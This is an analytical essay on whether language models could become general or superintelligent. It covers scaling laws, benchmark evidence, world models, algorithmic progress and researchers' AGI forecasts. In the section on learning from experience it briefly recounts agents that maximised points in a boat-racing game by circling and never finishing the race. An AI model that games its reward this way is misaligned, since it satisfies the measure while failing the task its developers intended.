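Alfredo Vannacci (2026) disputes the comparison between people and machines in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that when we credit a person with intelligence, no other explanation of the behaviour is available. But engineers built language models to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and he thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do.

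However, if token prediction would account equally well for a correct proof and for nonsense, it can't explain why the proof is correct. GPT-2 also predicted tokens, and METR put its time horizon at two seconds. The firing of neurons accounts for everything a person says in the same limited sense, but nobody thinks this rules out the person's intelligence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly calls it a mistake to take next-token prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning, and also calls it a mistake to take broad performance as evidence of agency or humanlike understanding.

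Still, Vannacci is right that knowing how something was made can change the value of evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, compares the situation to buying fruit. A shopper in a grocery store can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a language model that writes a good essay than from a person who does. But that doesn't justify refusing all evidence. A shopper who had eaten the apple and grown a tree from its seeds would have no reason left to doubt that it was real.

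Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment, in which a table listing a good reply to every possible message would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. This is a sound objection to *defining* intelligence by behaviour, but the table can't explain how any actual model works, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible messages of 20 words. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant. He says language models prove that a much smaller system can produce mostly good outputs without being intelligent, but that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute.

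Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary to functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. The commentary's definition of intelligence leans towards functionalism, but its inference from behaviour to intelligence doesn't depend on that view, because someone who thinks intelligence is an inner process can still treat behaviour as a sign of that process.

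### Libraries, markets and language models

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a mind in the model. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, summarises the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers but leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly compresses a huge body of text and lets people rearrange it. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

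Cosma Shalizi, one of the four researchers behind that article, is blunter on his own website, where, writing as CRS (2025), he calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Henry Farrell restated the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to think of large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

New text is a difficulty for the cultural view, since a library contains only what somebody wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even an entirely new sentence can get all its meaning from the people whose words went into it. They think new names are harder to explain. Suppose a model repairing a program finds a fault that nobody had noticed and starts calling it "the Tuesday bug". No person ever used that name for that fault, so the model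 can't have borrowed the connection. One natural explanation is that the model intended to refer to the fault, which would give it a limited form of agency.

The cultural view conflicts with the *Nature* commentary, but it is compatible with the claim that language models could be parts of a superintelligent system, since such a system might well need something like a library. The view also led Farrell and colleagues to expect models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. That prediction fit the models of 2024 fairly well, but it is harder to reconcile with the scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 on games whose rules nobody had told them.

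### When weak results add up

A record made up of weak results can be strong. Whether it is depends on which rival explanations each new result rules out.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives an example from 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen moving in water. The movement might have been peculiar to that plant, so he tried others. It might have come from a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and those particles moved too. His experiments were nearly identical, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Physicists eventually showed that the water's molecules were knocking the particles about.

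Exams can have the opposite problem. Law, medicine and history look much more varied than pollen and powdered stone, but recall could explain how a model passes exams in all three.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Of 4,000 systems, 1,000 have general ability, 1,000 rely on a persuasive manner, 1,000 on recall, and 1,000 on heavy practice with particular types of problem. They take three tests, each designed to defeat one of the three substitutes for general ability. Systems that rely on that substitute pass 10% of the time, and all the others pass 90% of the time. The table shows how many systems have passed every test so far:

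| | At the start | After the test against manner | After the test against recall | After the test against practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 729 |
| Persuasive manner | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Recall | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 81 |
| Heavy practice | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 81 |
| **Share with general ability** | 25% | 32% | 45% | 75% |

Any one of these tests alone would raise the share to only 32%, but together they raise it to 75%. If all three had ruled out persuasive manner and nothing else, the share would have stopped at 33%, and more tests of that kind would not have raised it further.

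Real benchmark scores look uncomfortably like the second case. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One factor explained 90% of the variation. He measures the effective number of dimensions by a formula that amounts to dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares:

1 ÷ (0.900² + 0.066² + 0.019² + 0.009² + 0.006²) ≈ 1.2

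Five scores therefore gave little more information about the differences between models than one score would have. The cause is unclear, as it is for the factor that Ilić and Gignac found. Krakauer notes that later models may simply be better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived. This might mean that more distinct abilities were emerging, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

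Varying the source of evidence usually helps too, but not always. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes show that repeating one study can confirm a hypothesis more than adding a different one, depending on how biased the sources might be. They have in mind drug trials whose sponsors want a favourable result. AI companies that test their own models have a similar interest in the outcome.

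In February 2026, a commentary by Chen and colleagues argued that general intelligence was already here, citing evidence that ruled out more than exam scores could. Language models had correctly solved new Olympiad problems, so they were not just recalling answers or imitating the style of an expert. But heavy practice on problems with checkable answers was still a good explanation for much of their expert-level performance. That explanation predicts poor results on unfamiliar tasks, and a month later the best model scored only 0.5% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The commentary was therefore premature if general intelligence includes learning new things quickly.

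Later models finished the games, but by then the format was public. A sceptic can combine the rival explanations and say that these systems have read almost everything and practised almost everything with a checkable answer. This explains most of the record, but the more kinds of task the practice covers, the fewer abilities such a system lacks. Under the commentary's definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks has general intelligence however it acquired those abilities, while Russell's definition also requires it to learn new tasks quickly.

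### What the mathematics changed

The superhuman tier was nearly empty in February. Models had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to a paper on those results, quoted by Leiter Reports, the problems were "low-hanging fruit", any of which the right expert could easily have settled. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted the results, citing Terence Tao's view that the models were mostly searching and recombining existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open only because they were obscure.

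Nobody can say that about the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mowshowitz records that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so it is also hard to argue that AI simply found a famous problem that happened to suit it.

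The proof adds only limited support to the commentary, because Chen and colleagues never required superhuman discoveries, a standard hardly any person could meet. It does refute the objection that language models are only parrots, at least in mathematics, because there was no existing proof for Claude to repeat. Alpöge's guidance complicates this conclusion, but most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

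The reason Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave for discounting AI's new mathematics no longer holds. This does not undermine their main claim, because even excellent work in one subject does not show general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point when Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that there are still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's example is a good objection to Musk's claim, because a superintelligence has to outperform people in virtually every domain. It is a weaker objection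 to Chen and colleagues' argument, since plenty of intelligent people can't drive.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, took the proof to mean that AI can now do work more intellectually difficult than nearly every major human field requires. He thinks missing domain knowledge and context held models back elsewhere, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. This assumes that models find tasks hard in roughly the same order as people do, which their uneven results contradict. Wang also treats missing context as an exception, but picking up the context of an unfamiliar job is a large part of what Russell means by general-purpose AI.

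The proof fits the comparison with libraries least well. A library leaves the reasoning to its readers, but for most of OpenAI's October papers the user did little more than ask the question. However, Farrell and colleagues did expect that models might reveal unsuspected connections between distant parts of human knowledge, and people still have to decide which discoveries are important. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that this kind of judgement will become scarcer than proofs.

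## Whether more scale is enough, or a new design is needed

In November 2026 a language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in the same month six leading models failed to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Some researchers think larger versions of the same systems will overcome such failures. Others, including Russell, think the systems need new ideas. Both sides cite measurements of how prediction improves as developers spend more on training.

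### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources its developers used. The usual measure of error is loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

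Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Their results fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training text.

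The parameter term is inversely proportional to N^0.34, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with the same computing budget as an earlier one, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Putting both models into the formula gives:

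| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, so a small difference in loss can matter. Chinchilla's loss means that it gave the right token a 14.4% chance on average (using the geometric mean), compared with 13.6% for Gopher. With 7.7 times the parameters and the same text, Chinchilla's figure would be 15.0%, and with unlimited parameters and text, it would be 18.5%.

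These are only rough guides for much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the 2022 formula doesn't predict loss very well, and that its errors grew as the gap in computing widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. The formula is better for its original purpose, choosing how to divide a computing budget between parameters and data.

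### Why lower loss doesn't tell which abilities appear

A model's loss is an average over all tokens, so improvement on rare tokens barely changes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in a hard problem. A model that raises its probability of getting that token right from 1% to 90% has gained a valuable ability, but its loss falls by only ln(90) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00045, and slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower it more.

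An ability can also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake rises from 0.6% to 37%.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, so the figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to get solutions to open mathematics problems. The typical probability assigned to the right token had risen from 40% for GPT-4 to 47%, and nobody could have predicted the mathematical results from that change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares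 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He pointed out that the figure measures only the first stage of training and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. He set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

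| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models, but it scored well below both reasoning models. Better prediction did help, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points, but training for reasoning helped more, with almost no change in loss.

### Four things people call scaling

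Until about 2024, "scaling" meant making a model larger and training it on more text. It now also means training longer with rewards, letting a model reason longer before it answers, and putting more agents on a job. All four use more computing power, but the 2022 formula covers only the first.

The four have not advanced together. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. It couldn't separate the effects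 of reward training and longer reasoning, because developers increased both within the same few months.

These kinds of scaling also give different returns. On the charts OpenAI published with o1, using a hundred times more computing to answer questions raised the score on the AIME mathematics exam about twice as much as a hundredfold increase in reward training. If both trends continued in a straight line, it would take a 10,000-fold increase in reward training alone to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing used to answer.

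Then the original kind of scaling, in pretraining, picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but would take about one year at the new rate of 0.156. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, and the mathematics that followed makes it unlikely that the change is purely an artifact.

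Some disagreements about whether scaling is enough come from this shift in meaning, and both sides may be describing the same four models. Yann LeCun said before he left Meta in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. GPT-4.5's modest score supports his claim if he meant larger models and more text, but o3 is evidence against it if "scaling" includes reward training and long reasoning.

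In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on the subject, with answers from 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Respondents could have understood "current AI approaches" differently, with some counting o1's reasoning training as a current approach and others as a new one. Doubt about scaling was the majority view among those who answered, but they answered before the proofs of 2026 and might answer differently now.

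### LeCun's world models

The sceptics disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks it is a world model, and he wants to train one without predicting words or pixels at all. A system that predicts every pixel of a street scene wastes most of its effort on things that nobody could predict or needs to, such as how each leaf will move. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), works like this:

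1. The training program hides part of a video.
2. One network turns the visible part into a compact set of numbers, and a second network does the same for the hidden part.
3. A third network tries to predict the second set of numbers from the first. Because it never has to redraw the picture, the system can leave out the leaves and keep the car.
4. For a robot, researchers add actions, so that the system predicts what will follow if the arm moves left. The robot compares the predicted results of many possible movements and makes the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

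Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm running it could pick up and place objects it had never seen, in laboratories where nobody had trained it. Language models don't do this by themselves, so it is a success for the design. But a million hours is about 114 years of continuous viewing, so V-JEPA 2, like language models, learned from far more experience than a small child has.

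LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion with no plans to generate revenue. Other companies build world models that do produce pictures. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an agent can explore, though only for a few minutes and with few actions beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". More scale might improve them as much as it improved GPT-2. The best data for them would be first-person videos of everyday tasks, but these are much scarcer than text, and some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook.

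LeCun's criticism of language models has held up less well than his proposed alternative. Small transformers can build an internal representation of an Othello board, and GPT-6 Astra finished games whose rules it had to discover, so a language model can evidently form some kind of world model. He may still be right that predicting text is a poor way to learn a world model for physical work, where most of what matters is never written down.

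### Learning from experience, and from little of it

Richard Sutton objects that a language model learns to predict what people would write, and stops learning when its developers freeze its parameters. An animal acts, finds out what happens, and keeps adjusting for the rest of its life. Only experience can correct a learner that confuses what a person would say about an action with what the action will do.

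Sutton is also known for the "Bitter Lesson", his observation that general methods using a lot of computing usually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many people take this as an argument for scaling language models. But these models start from text, which is itself human knowledge, so the lesson could also imply that systems that learn for themselves will eventually overtake them.

His former student David Silver is trying this approach. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, which beat the best chess programs without studying any human games. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that will avoid human data. Chess has a clear result to learn from, but in most of life it is unclear what deserves a reward. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

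A system that learns from experience may also still need a lot of it. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while a writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours before taking a driving test. Reward training has brought language models partway towards what Sutton advocates, since they now learn from the results of their own attempts at mathematics and programming, but most of what they know still comes from text.

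Ilya Sutskever, who argued in 2023 that good enough prediction requires understanding, now thinks language models generalise far worse than people. In a November 2025 interview, he compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a second student, who does well after only 100 hours, to have the better career, because that student must have had something besides practice. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is why models that score so well on tests can disappoint at work.

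He divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling up to 2025, and a new age of research "just with big computers". He expects present methods to keep improving without supplying what is missing, and said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not be transformative. By the 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase in computing would roughly halve both of the error terms that developers can reduce, so his view implies that reducing this error would not supply what is missing.

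His diagnosis fits the gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on freelance work, and it is a version of the explanation that high scores come from practice. But he won't describe the missing principle, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is working on it. Without a description, nobody can check whether a newer model has acquired it.

Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, doubts that a language model can invent anything truly new by itself. He compares one to a net that more data and parameters make denser but that always has holes. He wants to join it to a symbolic system, which stores concepts explicitly and can revise them after training. In an early demonstration, his company's platform was asked for a strong but flexible sheet and suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's author and editor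 asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the same thing and got a design that looked similar to them. Given the mathematical results of late 2026, the claim that language models can't produce anything new can be true only if "new" is defined very strictly.

### Predicted limits that fell

The best argument for continuing with language models is that they have repeatedly done things people said they would never do. In 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because he thought no text explained this. The next year, GPT-4 easily answered questions about situations like this. Similar predictions failed for block puzzles, Olympiad proofs without a checker, and games without instructions.

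Predictions about scaling have also done badly. In late 2024, news reports claimed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* pointed out that over the previous year the leading companies had released surprisingly strong small models, but no much larger ones that were dramatically better. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare scaling dead, because nobody outside the companies knew which ideas they had already tried, and OpenAI's 2026 figures proved them right. They also warned against trusting industry leaders, who had switched quickly from one confident story to another.

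This record has two limitations. People remember a failed prediction, such as the one about table-pushing, better than a doubt that is still open, such as whether a model can learn a new job by doing it for a few weeks. Also, models overcame several of the limits only after developers added something, such as written reasoning or notes. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that systems built on language models will keep improving than that larger models alone would have been enough.

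The blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, this wouldn't delay it much. Companies scale up their current systems because that still works. If it stopped working, they would all put their researchers, money and computers into finding an alternative, and a search that large would probably find one if it exists.

The events of 2024 are a fair, small-scale test of this argument. OpenAI released o1, which gave the industry a way to improve models besides making them larger, two months before the reports of trouble with larger models. Epoch AI's index shows faster progress in that period.

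But reward training was an addition that developers could apply to language models they already had. A completely different design might need new kinds of data and years of engineering before it could compete. For example, Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, but the field then favoured hand-written rules for decades. Alexander's defenders can answer that those decades had few researchers and hardly any computing power by today's standards. That makes another fifty-year wait very unlikely, but not a five-year one. Whether five years counts as "much delay" depends on why someone is asking.

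### How much comes from better algorithms

In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had usually been too high. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so most of these models used less than five times as many operations as GPT-4.

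backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reward training. A reply there adds that the word "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power each year's methods need to reach the same ability. The standard estimate for 2012 to 2023 is a factor of about 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 6, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16 and 60 for models catching up to a level others have already reached. The 16 to 60 range probably overstates progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders' published work and from the answers the leaders' models give.

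Even at the lower rates, a fixed amount of computing would become 100 times as effective in 4.2 years (at a factor of 3 a year) or 2.6 years (at a factor of 6). If better methods and more computing are interchangeable, Sutskever's hundredfold increase could therefore arrive fairly soon without larger computers.

Scale and new designs aren't entirely interchangeable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help very little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Crediting the whole factor of 4 to the algorithm would ignore the contribution of the larger scale.

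Finding better methods also takes computers, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Quadrupling computing while keeping labour the same would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his statement about algorithms, because developers can use enormous amounts of computing on experiments and comparatively little on the final training run.

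Kaplan's statement counts against the sceptics at least as much as it supports them. It means that progress didn't come mainly from making models bigger, which is sometimes taken as evidence for their view. But the better methods produced Claude models that are still language models, so a long series of improvements achieved a great deal without a change of design.

### Three futures for language models

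A language model could be the core of a superintelligent system, with tools, notes and checkers around it. This design is the natural extension of current systems, and it comes closest to the whole-system claim. According to Raschka, the first stage of training gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge. It may therefore be odd to insist, as a purist would, that the core work without the additions.

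In another future, the language model is one of several similarly important parts. A robot might use something like V-JEPA 2 to predict physical events and a language model to understand requests and draw on written knowledge. Cao's symbolic system would also include a language model. In both cases, the component claim would be true and the whole-system claim false.

Language models could also help to invent a successor that doesn't contain them. The component claim would then be false, even if the successor could not have been built without them. Pachocki thinks that AI research could follow the same path as mathematics, with a rush of fundamental advances in the first stage of training "as soon as 2027". OpenAI says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models, although it attributes the faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment.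 Such advances might only produce better language models. But a system good enough at research could also find the design that LeCun or Sutton is looking for, and the large search that Alexander describes would then include millions of AI systems doing research.

These futures are hard to tell apart in 2026 because all of them begin with language models getting better at research and engineering. Success at mathematics supports the first and third futures about equally. One example of evidence for the second would be a robot or scientific system that no language model could match and that stopped working when its builders removed its world model.

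### Current forecasts

In late November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means an agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking a typical person can. The forecast is about ability, so it would come true whether the agent was a language model with notes or something entirely different. With so little time left, though, it is hard to see how the agent could be anything but a development of current systems.

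His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity. In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%. That uncertainty is consistent with his short timeline only if he expects researchers to find any missing ideas very quickly, which is close to Alexander's position.

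In his 2025 interview, Sutskever gave a longer estimate of 5 to 20 years for a system that can learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. He assumed that someone first has to discover how people generalise so well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a much shorter estimate. Its naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away, assuming that nothing in the present approach prevents it.

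These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. A system could do most of what a typical person can by the end of 2027, as Legg thinks likely, and still need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar job. That system would meet Legg's forecast of minimal AGI without being the kind of learner Sutskever forecasts.
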